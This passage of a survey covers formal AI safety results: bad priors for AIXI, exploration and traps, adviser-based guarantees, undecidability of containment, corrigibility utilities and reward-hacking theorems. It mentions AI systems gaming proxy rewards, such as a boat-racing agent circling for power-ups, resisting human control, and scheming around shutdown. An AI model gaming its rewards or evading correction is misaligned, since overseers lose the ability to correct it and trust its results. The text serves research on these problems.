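With equal weights this comes to 0.5 for every p, so no policy is better than tossing a coin. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, always going left earns 0.9 and always going right earns 0.1.

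Learning doesn't help as long as the weights are equal. Imagine a game of ten rounds in which either left or right pays each time, and give all 1,024 possible sequences the same weight. If left pays in the first nine rounds, the two remaining sequences, one ending in left and the other in right, are equally probable, so the agent has learned nothing about the last round. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved a general version of this for search algorithms, known as the "no free lunch" theorem. Simplicity weights make left more probable in the last round, because a program that prints ten lefts is usually shorter than one that prints nine lefts and a right.

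The Legg–Hutter measure can't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many computable environments and the weights must have a finite total. Some environments have to count for more than others, and the choice of which ones gives the measure its content but is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

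One way to avoid weights is to call a policy *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a policy and a rival ever behave differently, there is some history after which the policy goes left, say, and the rival goes right. Some environment takes both of them through that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that goes left and 0 forever to any other. The policy does better than its rival there, so the rival doesn't do at least as well in every environment. A program for this environment needs to store only one finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if the policy isn't.

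This argument is close to Shah's about utility functions, with a rigged environment in place of a rigged utility function. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends this argument to policies that act at random. The rigged environments are very simple, so the problem remains in much smaller classes of environments.

### How a bad prior ruins AIXI

We therefore need to weight the environments, and weights based on Kolmogorov complexity depend on the programming language we use to measure it. The choice of language usually matters little. A translator between two languages has a fixed length, so switching languages changes the complexity of any object by at most a constant. For a system that only predicts a sequence, switching also adds at most a constant number of errors.

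Leike and Hutter found that AIXI has no such protection. Their proof constructs what they call a dogmatic prior:

1. Pick any computable policy π, such as "do nothing", and a small number ε.
2. Let ξ be the weighted mixture of all computable environments under an ordinary universal prior.
3. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent does what π would do. After the first departure from π, it pays 0 forever.
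4. Form a new prior that gives weight ½ to ν and ε/2 to ξ. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the new prior is universal too.
5. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights.
6. If the agent departs from π, it gets nothing if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise. Its expected reward is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

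So AIXI follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε. If π is to do nothing and ε = 0.01, AIXI will do nothing until it expects less than one per cent of the maximum reward from doing so. The threat of punishment may be false, but AIXI would have to deviate from π to find out. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each bit predicted correctly, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing.

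The intelligence measure has the same problem. Under some universal priors, AIXI scores close to the bottom of the scale, and under others, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the top.

Requiring a short translator to and from some reference language would not exclude every contrived language. A dogmatic language with ε = 0.01 needs only about 7 extra bits to run programs written in the ordinary one. In the other direction, apart from fixed costs, the translator mainly has to describe π, and that description is short when π is "do nothing". The requirement also leaves open which reference language to choose. Markus Müller looked for a natural choice based on how easily languages simulate one another, but the mathematical object he needed does not exist.

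A commenter in the online discussion *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* thinks developers should give the agent a "pure learning" phase rather than look for a single correct prior. In this phase, an operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it try various actions until it learns that the threat was empty. This would work if none of those actions did lasting damage.

### Agents that try everything

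Hutter and others have designed agents that explore more than AIXI does. The strongest guarantee for them is *strong asymptotic optimality*, which requires the agent's expected future reward to approach that of the best policy in every computable environment, with probability 1. The comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent caught in a trap that no policy could escape counts as optimal.

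Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent that meets even this forgiving standard will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated. Their only assumption, which they call "No Heaven", is that the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever.

Suppose the agent has tried some sequence of actions, such as walking off a roof, exactly five times and never does so again. There is a computable environment that matches its entire experience but gives the maximum reward forever after a sixth attempt. The agent has to approach optimal performance there too, and it can't tell that environment from the real one without trying again. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts, so the agent must try every computable course of action infinitely often, as long as the opportunity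 keeps coming up. If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7 per cent, and this falls towards zero as the attempts continue.

The agent can avoid destruction only if it stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Michael Cohen and his colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world that could no longer destroy itself would have lost much of its power to act. They compare this to mental hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives people the capacity to destroy themselves.

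This very general theorem covers every agent with the guarantee, including any designed later, and it is not trivial because it rules out combining the guarantee with lasting safety in a dangerous world. A designer can use it as a reason to seek a weaker guarantee, and AIXI already falls short of the full one. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe button always gives a reward of ½, while a second button gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, if it ever gives a reward at all. If a Bayesian agent with a particular prior tries the second button at step 100 and gets nothing, it puts the chance that the button will ever give a reward at 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, against 0.5 for the safe button, so the agent stops exploring. It may miss a lot of reward as a result, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable.

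### Regret bounds and traps

Vanessa Kosoy's research programme in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* starts from AIXI and looks for guarantees that hold in each environment of a stated class, not just on average over a prior. These are usually *regret bounds*, which limit how far the agent's total reward can fall behind a benchmark. If total regret over T steps grows like √T, average regret per step shrinks like 1/√T, so 100 times as many steps cut it to a tenth. Kosoy expects a proof to reduce the problem of showing that an AI is safe to becoming confident in the model's assumptions, as in cryptography, so it wouldn't make people certain.

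The main obstacle is *traps*, states that permanently reduce the reward an agent can get. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two environments. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 per step, but taking action b even once reduces the reward to 0 forever. In the other, a and b are swapped. An agent that starts with a with probability p loses about (1 − p)T on average in the first environment and pT in the second, so its expected regret is at least about T/2 in one of them. This resembles the left–right example, except that here the agent cannot recover by using what it learned.

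Most learning theory avoids traps by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, or that someone resets it from time to time. These assumptions are reasonable for a video game, but they exclude surgery, driving and most of the situations that worry safety researchers.

Environments without traps can still be hard to learn. Kosoy considers a terminal that gives no reward until the agent enters an n-bit password. Describing this environment takes only about n bits more than describing the same terminal without a password, but finding the password takes around 2ⁿ attempts. So even when traps are excluded, no learner can have a regret bound that grows only modestly with the complexity of the environment.

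### What an adviser adds

In her 2019 paper, Kosoy deals with traps by letting the agent hand any decision to an adviser. She assumes the adviser never enters a trap and takes the best long-term action with at least a small probability. The agent acts alone only when the action is safe under all its remaining hypotheses. If the planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, her bound on total regret grows 1,000-fold, while the number of delegated decisions grows only tenfold. The agent can also end up performing much better than its adviser.

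The result covers only a finite list of hypotheses, each with finitely many states and actions, and the list must include the true one. The worst-case bound also worsens quickly as the list grows. Average regret can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. With 1,000 hypotheses, that requires a horizon of more than 10¹⁸ steps, even if we set the bound's unspecified constant to 1. At one step per second, that is longer than the age of the universe. The bound is therefore vacuous for any practical horizon with that many hypotheses, though Kosoy expected that other kinds of bound were possible.

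Cohen and colleagues kept the full class of computable environments and gave up optimality. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by deferring to a mentor, which it does less and less often. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor. But Mentee is an idealised Bayesian agent like AIXI, so nobody can build it exactly, and the guarantee puts no bound on how long it takes to catch up with the mentor.

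Access to a mentor isn't enough for an agent to avoid catastrophe without further assumptions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that in general any algorithm either asks its mentor for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They got a positive result by assuming that the mentor's behaviour is simple enough that an algorithm could learn it if mistakes were harmless.

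In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) then covered environments with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. An agent in such an environment may never see the same state twice, so they assumed that lessons from one state carry over to similar states, less reliably the less similar they are. Under this assumption, average regret and the rate of asking for help both go to zero.

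The theorem compares the agent with its mentor, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will do any better than the mentor. Someone also has to supply a measure of similarity, and two situations can look alike but differ in a detail that makes an action fatal. The guarantee also weakens quickly as states become more complex. If it takes n numbers to describe a state, the bound on total regret over T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With ten numbers, halving the bound on average regret takes about four million times as many steps.

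All these results depend on an adviser whom people can trust in the situations the AI will face. Testers can check a surgeon's record before she supervises a surgical robot, but they would find it much harder to check whether anyone could give safe advice to a system doing things no human has done.

### Worlds the agent cannot represent

AIXI and Kosoy's agent with an adviser both assume that the true environment is among their hypotheses, which learning theorists call *realisability*. This assumption is doubtful for any agent smaller than the world it lives in. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that an exact description of the physical world would take far more computing than the agent has. The assumption is even harder to meet when the world contains other agents. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while he simulates her, neither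 simulation ever finishes. Even AIXI's enormous class contains only computable environments, so it leaves out a world with a second AIXI, which isn't computable.

Kosoy and Alexander Appel's answer is *infra-Bayesianism*, in which a hypothesis may describe only part of the world. For each action, the hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and the agent plans for the worst distribution in the set. A household robot might use a single distribution for how a cup slides and a set of distributions for what people will do.

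For example, suppose under the true hypothesis, a delivery robot's chance of success is between 0.6 and 0.9 on the left route and between 0.5 and 1 on the right route, depending on the pedestrians. The worst cases are 0.6 and 0.5, so the benchmark is 0.6. The benchmark V* is the maximum over actions of the minimum expected reward over the allowed distributions, and regret after T rounds is T × V* minus the total expected reward. A robot with low regret will succeed on at least about 60 per cent of its deliveries, whatever the pedestrians do within those limits.

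The hypothesis is now much more likely to be true, but it guarantees less. Even if the pedestrians on the right always step aside, so that the route would succeed every time, the theorem guarantees only 0.6. A hypothesis vague enough to be true of any world would allow every outcome, so its benchmark would be 0. Agents avoid this if some sharper hypothesis in their list is also true, because low regret on the whole list means doing about as well as the best guarantee from any true hypothesis. The result can therefore cover more environments without guaranteeing less only if the agent can find regularities that really hold.

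Appel and Kosoy proved regret bounds for a broad class of such problems. When the agent repeats a task of fixed length, halving the average regret takes about 4 times as many attempts, compared with 8 times under an earlier bound. The repetition matters because each attempt starts afresh, so mistakes don't carry over. Their algorithm is also too slow to be practical.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026) solved the speed problem for a narrower setting in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. A *bandit* is an environment with no memory, like a row of slot machines, so the agent's choices never change the situation it faces next. They also assume that the rewards and the constraints on average outcomes are linear. The simplest version of their learner keeps a cautious guess about which average outcomes each action can have. It picks the action whose worst outcome within the guess is best,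 repeats it many times, and enlarges the guess if the average result falls outside it. A refined version runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows manageably with the size of the problem, and its regret is about √T, which no learner can substantially improve on.

They also showed that several small generalisations of this setting are NP-hard, so they probably have no fast algorithm. The result therefore seems to lie near the limit of efficient computation, and it is still far from covering an agent that plans in a world where its actions have lasting consequences.

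The problem of traps remains largely unsolved within the programme. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* acknowledges that neither theory has a good account of what an agent should do when its environment might contain them. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy suggests that a future theory of agents that reason about their own computations could explain how to navigate traps. She has also proposed giving the agent some actions that people already know to be safe and letting it use them to discover others. The guarantee would then compare the agent only with the best policy it could reach in this way, so an agent that started with too few safe actions could satisfy the guarantee while achieving very little.

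## Undecidability theorems and other impossibility results

The guarantees for learning agents describe how an agent will behave if certain premises hold. Other theorems concern what people can find out about a system before running it, and most are negative results. They cover every method of checking that could be programmed.

### Rice's theorem and its safety version

A program *halts* if it finishes instead of running forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will halt on that input. If such a predictor existed, it would be wrong about a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite, looping forever if the prediction is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever".

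In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs do. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input, not on how its code is written. "Never prints a number above 9" is semantic, while "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it. It is *undecidable* if no algorithm can correctly determine, in finite time for every program, whether the program has it. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable.

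Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, prove a version for safety:

1. Suppose there is a perfect harm-checker. It takes any program and input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running the program would harm people.
2. Pick any computation T. It only calculates and has no contact with the outside world, so it can't hurt anyone.
3. Write a new program that runs T and then does something harmful, such as cutting off a hospital's power.
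4. The new program does harm exactly if T halts.
5. Give the new program to the checker without running it. The answer reveals whether T halts.
6. Since this works for any T, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So there is no such checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as one that takes the state of the world as input and can simulate any other program. Containing it would require a procedure that blocks it whenever it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. No algorithm can do this in general, so they conclude that total containment is impossible and that the best anyone can hope for is a small but positive error rate. Rice's theorem also implies that no algorithm can decide in general whether a machine is superintelligent, so people might not know that one had arrived.

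### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself. An example shows why no general method can answer this. Suppose that printing 0 is harmless and printing 1 is harmful. A program that runs some computation T and then prints 0 is safe whether or not T halts. If its next modification replaces every 0 with a 1, the modified program does harm exactly if T halts. A general method for predicting its safety would therefore again solve the halting problem.

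Gumbau Mezquita's own proof is more abstract and has a gap. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether a modification leaves its safety status unchanged. He then infers that no algorithm could decide this even for programs already known to be safe. But in the example he gives to show that his conditions can be met, the modification makes every program unsafe, so an algorithm can decide the question for safe programs by always answering "no". The example with 0 and 1 avoids this because the original program is safe in either case.

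He derives a trade-off between safety and generality from his theorem. He holds that a general intelligence must be able to modify itself without restriction, but that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. He argues that adding a second AI as a supervisor doesn't help, because a supervisor weaker than the system will miss some violations, and an equally capable one is just as hard to certify as reliable. Finite tests don't help either, because for any fixed schedule of tests, some system behaves well on exactly the tested inputs and badly on all others.

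### What the theorems leave open

Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that is right about every program, but it doesn't show that any particular program can't be checked. For example, we can prove in one line that a program that prints the last digit of its input will never print a number above 9, even though there are infinitely many possible inputs.

A checker that may answer "don't know" can be right every time it gives a verdict. Programmers use such checkers every day. Some compilers, for example, reject any code they can't show to handle memory safely, including some that would have worked. A cautious harm-checker would reject the program in the proof, since it contains an instruction to do harm, and a builder who wanted approval would write a different program. Alfonseca and colleagues suggest accepting a positive error rate, but people can instead accept that the checker will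 reject some safe programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people can predict what some programs will do, and that billions of programs run on connected machines without a proof of safety. But they deny that builders could restrict themselves to a class of programs that can be checked, because a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language, in which people can write any program, and would respond to the whole state of the world. The language is a weak reason, because a thermostat's program is easy to check even if it is written in a general-purpose language such as Python.

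What the system will do matters more. The undecidability result applies in full to an assistant that controls a hospital's power and will run any program its users supply for as long as the program takes, because a user can give it the program from the proof. If the assistant stops every such program after a billion steps, a checker can simulate those steps and see what happens. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes a similar distinction. No algorithm can decide in general whether an agent that hackers have altered will ever start resisting human control, but auditors can efficiently check whether it does so within a fixed number of steps, and they can repeat the check.

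One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples has since come to support the optimists. A *busy beaver* is a simple idealised computer that, among all those with the same number of internal states, writes the most symbols before halting. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2021 it was still unknown whether the record holder for five states, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, was the busy beaver, because researchers had not managed to analyse about 40 other machines. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that it was, and checked the proof by computer. The general problem remains undecidable, and larger machines quickly get harder to analyse, but the proof shows that people can still settle a particular case.

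The claim about self-modification has a similar weakness. Imagine a heating controller that rewrites its schedule every night but must pass every command through a fixed limit of 25 °C. A proof that no rewrite can alter the limit covers all future versions of the controller, even if it never stops changing. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply when a system can make only certain kinds of modification, but he counts this as a loss of generality. His trade-off then follows mostly from defining a general system as one that can rewrite itself without limits. The theorem doesn't estimate how much ability an AI would lose by leaving one component alone, which is an engineering question.

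His argument about tests also depends on the system misbehaving only on inputs the testers don't try. If a system misbehaves on 1 per cent of inputs and the testers pick 1,000 inputs at random, its chance of passing them all is about 1 in 23,000. Random tests are much less useful against a failure that occurs on one input in a billion, or against a system that can detect testing.

### Systems that always halt

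*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts Rice's theorem and concludes that developers should build AI systems from a few components proven safe, combined only in ways that preserve safety, instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems after building them. This method can still produce infinitely many different systems.

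Their main requirement is that the system always halts. A standard neural network meets this requirement because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input. Suppose we have a judge, a program that decides whether a given output is acceptable for a given input. If the input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and a checker can run the network on each one and pass the results to the judge. Whether the network is safe is then decidable.

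Agents can lose this property, because an agent may call a network repeatedly until it considers its task finished, which might never happen. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent to stop, or a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs any possible reward. The counter seems better, because the penalty works only if the agent actually maximises reward minus penalty.

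A decidable question may still take too long to answer. A system that reads 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10³⁰¹. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ inputs per second for the age of the universe would check fewer than 10³⁶ of them. The same computer could check every 80-bit input in about two weeks, but 80 bits is only ten characters. Melo and colleagues call checking every input "decidable, though intractable" and look for shortcuts.

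Their most practical shortcut is to run the judge while the system is in use. If the judge rejects an output, a filter replaces it with a harmless default. This needs no search through inputs, and it works for any network that halts, including ones nobody has trained yet. But most of the difficulty then lies in building the judge. For example, if an AI writes software, the judge has to decide whether that software is harmful, which Alfonseca and colleagues proved undecidable. A judge could refuse any software that comes without a proof of safety, so the filter is more useful when designers make the AI's outputs easy to check.

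Gumbau Mezquita objects that Melo and colleagues have only relocated the problem. He cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds in every finite system. Checking one finite system is possible in principle, but he thinks a certificate for a self-modifying AI would have to cover whichever finite system it turns into next. That requirement seems too strong. If an AI has a fixed amount of memory, its rewritten versions have to fit in that memory too, so they are among the machine's finitely many states. His objection works better against an AI that can keep adding hardware. He is more convincing when he points out that even a single finite system can be infeasible to check. The rules of chess, for example, determine the best move in every position, but no computer can search all of the roughly 10⁴⁴ positions.

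### The Alignment Trap

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes further and argues that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. The argument starts from a supposed paradox. Developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task, but to teach a system a safety rule, they would need examples that only someone with a complete list could provide. Ordinary machine learning counts against the second step, since networks learn to recognise cats from examples even though nobody can write down complete rules for what a cat looks like. These networks still make mistakes, so the argument may count against perfect safety, but it doesn't show that safety is unachievable.

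Yao also presents five impossibility results. One is that safe policies have measure zero, meaning that a policy picked at random would almost certainly be unsafe. But developers don't pick policies at random, so this doesn't show that safe policies are hard to find. Whole numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers, yet they are easy to find by rounding. Another result is that verifying safety is coNP-complete, so there is probably no fast algorithm that handles every case. This is a reasonable warning about worst cases, but it assumes that a system could implement any function on a large set of inputs. It also leaves open how hard it is to verify a system designed to be verifiable.

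The other results concern the rarity of disasters in training data, the amount of information in safety rules and a conflict between training for capability and training for safety. The last is an empirical claim about training, which mathematics alone can't establish. Yao claims that safety rules are too incompressible for any feasible network to store, but elsewhere he calls safety "a highly compressible concept". He also argues that the tolerable error rate must shrink to zero as AI becomes more capable. That would follow if the possible damage grew without limit, but there are only about eight billion people to harm, so the tolerable rate could level off at a tiny positive number. Unlike zero, that rate would be a target engineers could work towards, though it would be very hard to achieve.

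### What agreement costs

An impossibility result is more useful if it includes quantities that a designer can change. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a conversation. There are N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives, such as honesty and helpfulness. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until their expectations about every objective agree to within ε, with high probability. They are cooperative and rational and have unlimited computing power, so alignment in the real world should be at least as hard. Even so, in the worst case they must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

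M × N² × log(1/ε).

For 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and ε = 0.001 (which makes the base-2 logarithm about 10), the formula gives 100 million bits, ignoring a constant factor. That is about 12 megabytes, the size of a few photographs. Aran Nayebi concludes that aligning AI with "all human values" is intractable, but this bound supports that conclusion only if the number of values is astronomical. His most extreme case has a separate objective for every possible state of the world.

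A second, more worrying bound holds under further assumptions about how the agents communicate. The resources the agents need are then also proportional to D, the number of states that an objective might depend on. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a state, D is about 10³⁰. Agents that have limited computing power and learn by sampling can, in the worst case, need resources that grow exponentially with D. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, concludes that *reward hacking*, in which an AI scores well without doing what its designers want, is "globally inevitable" in large task spaces, because samples miss rare states with high losses.

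These lower bounds hold for the hardest objectives, and others may be far easier to agree on. Like the "no free lunch" theorem, the bounds matter most when knowing about one state doesn't help you predict another. By contrast, the rule "Never cut the power to an occupied building" covers a vast number of states in one sentence. Nayebi also proved that the agents can eventually reach agreement, with upper bounds fairly close to his lower ones.

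Nayebi's practical advice follows from the formulas. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a summary of his two projects, he recommends having few objectives and focusing tests on the states where failure would be most dangerous. He also notes that AIs need to agree with people but not necessarily with one another, and that without agreement among AIs, the effort required to reach agreement grows with N instead of N².

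One critic objected that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, might already supply almost everything an AI needs to know about human values. Developers would then only have to add a short pointer to that knowledge. Nayebi replied that a pointer is an index into a large space of possibilities, and that the model has to do the work of telling those possibilities apart during pretraining. The critic agreed but noted that 30 trillion tokens of text amount to about 10¹⁵ bits, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

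The critic seems to have the stronger practical argument. Nayebi's theorem counts bits but doesn't measure how hard they are to communicate, and 10¹⁵ bits is ten million times as many as in the example with 1,000 objectives. But a short pointer can still be hard to get right. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about reversed preferences suggests that pointers to someone's values and to the negation of those values might differ by only a few bits.

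### A guarantee for five objectives

Since aligning AI with many objectives may take a lot of resources, Nayebi proposes aligning it with a very small set of them. A system is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues listed five conditions for corrigibility: the system shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from asking, doesn't try to get itself shut down, builds only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. Nayebi proves that no single reward function can secure all five conditions across a class of environments in which the agent can tamper with its own reward. He therefore gives the agent five separate utilities, with weights that put safety first.

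In the simplest version, an assistant sees part of the situation and may send a message to a person. It can then act at once, which disables its off switch, or wait for the person to decide, or shut itself off. The weights in this table are examples that satisfy Nayebi's conditions when the task is worth between −1 and 1.

| Utility | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or shutting itself off | 7 |
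| Switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before, down to −1 if not | 5 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Low impact | 0 if other options remain open, down to −1 if not | 3 |
| Task | −1 to 1 | 1 |

Deference favours waiting over acting at once by 2 × 7 = 14 points. Truthfulness, low impact and the task could together favour acting by at most 2 × 4 + 3 + 2 × 1 = 13 points. Switch access can't favour acting, because acting disables the switch. So the best policy is to wait, however valuable the task is.

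A trained system would have only approximate versions of these utilities, and it would plan imperfectly. Nayebi bounds the probability that it fails to wait, lies or has an avoidable impact. With the weights in the table, and the most favourable value of a constant in the impact penalty, the bound is

7/3 × (planning error + 4 × utility error).

The chance of failure per decision is at most about 12 per cent if both errors are 0.01, but the bound rises to a vacuous 117 per cent if both are 0.1. An error of 0.1 is small on a total score that runs from −20 to 12. Larger gaps between the weights improve the bound, but they also magnify any mistake in learning the heavily weighted utilities. Nayebi extends the guarantee to many steps and to agents that create successors, and shows that the probability of failure grows only linearly with the errors.

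The theorem covers any architecture, but its demanding premise already contains much of the conclusion, since an agent whose strongest preference is to wait for permission will wait for permission. The theorem adds exact conditions on the weights and an estimate of how much error the scheme can tolerate. It doesn't explain how to train a system that has these utilities. Critics doubted in particular that developers could build an AI that cares about deference at each step without scheming to secure more of it later. Nayebi answered that his four safety utilities test only the current step, so the agent can't score higher on them by planning ahead. That is true of the utilities as he defines them, but a trained network might learn something else.

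Corrigibility also doesn't make a system beneficial. Nayebi proves that a corrigible assistant can do more harm than good on average. To rule this out, he assumes that shutting down does no harm on average and that the overseer switches the assistant off whenever, given what the overseer knows, its proposed action would be worse than doing nothing. An overseer who doesn't understand the proposal may still approve something terrible.

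One reader asked for "don't kill all the humans" to be part of the provable core. Nayebi said that designers could include it among the options that the low-impact utility protects. Someone would still have to choose those options and teach the system to recognise when it is about to close one off.

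## Reward hacking and the theorem that only trivial proxies are safe

Nayebi's guarantee assumes the agent already has roughly the right utilities. In practice, developers train an agent on a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that stands in for what they want. The agent may then raise the score in ways nobody intended. In one boat-racing game, an agent learned to go in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the course. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: a number that tracks something valuable tends to stop tracking it once people aim at the number.

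Theorists have tried to find out which proxies are safe to optimise, whatever the agent and however its developers train it. They have found that almost no proxy is safe when they consider every possible policy.

### What makes a proxy hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy is *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Writing J for expected total reward, this means that there are two policies π and π′ such that

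J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, so increasing the proxy score never reduces the true reward. The definition doesn't depend on the order in which training tries policies, because researchers can't yet predict that order well.

For example, a household robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at one point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning just the attic, the proxy score rises from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1.

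The definition is stricter in one respect than the everyday use of "hacking". Developers now train many language models on problems whose answers a program can check, and the checker sometimes accepts a wrong answer. Suppose that during training, correct answers rise from 40 to 50 per cent of all answers, while wrong answers that the checker accepts rise from 5 to 20 per cent of all answers. Wrong answers then make up 29 per cent of everything accepted, up from 11 per cent, but the model has still improved. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) separates this from reward hacking in Skalse and colleagues' sense, which requires the share of correct answers to fall while the accepted share rises.

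### Three actions and the general theorem

Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their proxy rewards are 0, 1.5 and 2. If the agent can't randomize its choice, both rewards rank its options in the same order, so the proxy is unhackable.

But an agent can randomise, as language models do when they sample their answers. A policy that takes the first action 45 per cent of the time and the third 55 per cent of the time scores 1.1 on both rewards. If the agent switches from this policy to always taking the second action, the proxy reward rises to 1.5 and the true reward falls to 1. Allowing randomised policies therefore makes the proxy hackable, even though neither reward has changed.

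Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every proxy has this problem. If the agent may randomise freely, two reward functions are unhackable only if one is constant, giving every policy the same score, or the two are equivalent, ranking all policies identically. The agent can learn nothing from a constant reward, and a designer who could write down a reward equivalent to the true one would not need a proxy. The theorem holds in every environment with finitely many states and actions.

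The reason is that a policy's expected reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, counting later visits less. The expected reward is the sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Policies with equal expected reward therefore lie on parallel lines, like the contours of an evenly sloping hillside. If the contours for the true and proxy rewards run in different directions, there is always a change in policy that raises one reward and lowers the other.

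In the example, the agent can do this by shifting 10 percentage points of probability to the second action, 4 from the first and 6 from the third. This raises the proxy reward by 0.15 − 0.12 = 0.03 and lowers the true reward by 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02. The same shift, scaled down if necessary, works from any policy that takes all three actions some of the time. A set of policies can avoid the problem only if it has gaps, as the set of three pure actions does.

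Skalse and colleagues showed that the theorem still holds if we consider only policies whose scores are close to the best, or only those that nearly always take the same action in a given state. These sets are smaller, but each still contains some policies along with every sufficiently small change to them.

The theorem rules out any proxy that is both simpler than the true reward and safe under any amount of optimisation, so it is far from trivial. Skalse and colleagues conclude that no one can guarantee that a reward for a narrow task will never conflict with people's broader values. They recommend restricting the available policies, limiting optimisation or not relying on reward maximisation at all.

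But the theorem doesn't predict that hacking will happen. An agent that fully maximises the proxy in the example always takes the third action, which is also the best one. The definition covers any pair of policies, including pairs that training would never compare, and it treats a loss of a millionth of a point the same as a disaster. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Alexander Pan and others in which hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

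*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the result to agents that have the right reward but plan with an inaccurate learned model of their environment. Some change of policy will raise expected reward in the model but lower it in reality, unless the model and reality rank all policies the same way or one of them ranks all policies equally. Expected reward isn't linear in a model's predictions, so the proof needs a different method, which also yields Skalse and colleagues' theorem as a special case.

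A guarantee is possible if we tolerate small mistakes. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 points, the agent plans about 100 steps ahead, and we accept a wrong ranking of two options unless they differ by more than one point both in the model and in reality. The formula in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* then requires the model's predicted probabilities to be within about 0.01 per cent of the real ones, for every action in every state. Nobody could check that for states the agent has never visited.

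### A finite list of policies

Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. With the three pure actions, for example, proxy rewards of 0, 0 and 2 meet these conditions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, any proxy that isn't constant either agrees with the true reward everywhere or reverses it.

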